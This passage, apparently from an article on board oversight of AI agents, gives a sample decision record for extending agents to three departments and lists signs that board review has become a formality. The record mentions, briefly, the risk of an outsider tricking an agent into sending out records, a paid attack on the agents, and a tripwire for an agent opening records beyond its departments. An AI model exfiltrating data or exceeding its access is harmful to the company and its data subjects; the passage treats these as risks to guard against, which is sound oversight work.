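| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Extend AI agents to three departments for six months; five in favour, two against |
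| Question estimated | Added chance, per year, of a breach costing about $500 million if all 12 departments join |
| Directors' estimates | Before: 0.2 to 20 points, median 1. After: 0.5 to 3 points, median 1 |
| Advice relied on | Both advisers on security; the finance director on savings |
| Main disagreement | Whether an outsider could trick an agent into sending out records |
| Best objection | The trial may be too short to attract a serious attacker |
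| Answer to it | The group will pay a security firm to attack the agents in the second month |
| Minority view | Two directors would wait for the security firm's results first |
| Tripwire | Any agent opens records outside its three departments: the head of security suspends it that day |
| Review | Six months from the vote; access ends then unless the board votes again |

Directors may worry that a frank record will help someone sue them. The Boeing shareholders did build their case from the company's own documents, but those documents also helped the directors by showing the board at work. Private estimates and AI transcripts of the meeting may also end up in court, so the company's lawyers should decide before the first meeting what to keep, and apply the same rule to every decision.

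### Signs that the procedure has become a formality

Boards can follow every step in the agenda without thinking. Nora Denzel, a director at several technology companies, calls the wider problem "vibe governance", in which a company has a policy and a tool but nobody can show that its controls work (CLS Blue Sky Blog). A chair should be suspicious if she sees several of these signs over a year:

- Directors' private estimates cluster around the figure in the management paper.
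- Second estimates are nearly always the same as the first, even after advisers have raised something new.
- The same person always objects, and no objection has ever changed a condition or a date.
- Managers choose both advisers.
- Tripwires go off, and each time somebody explains that the event didn't really count.
- The secretary drafts the reasons for the decision before the meeting.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, a board may approve 20 proposals in a row because its excellent managers drop weak ideas before the board sees them. The chair can check by asking which proposals managers dropped and why. Once a year, she can also show an old decision record, with the outcome hidden, to a director who missed that meeting and ask whether the reasons would have persuaded him.
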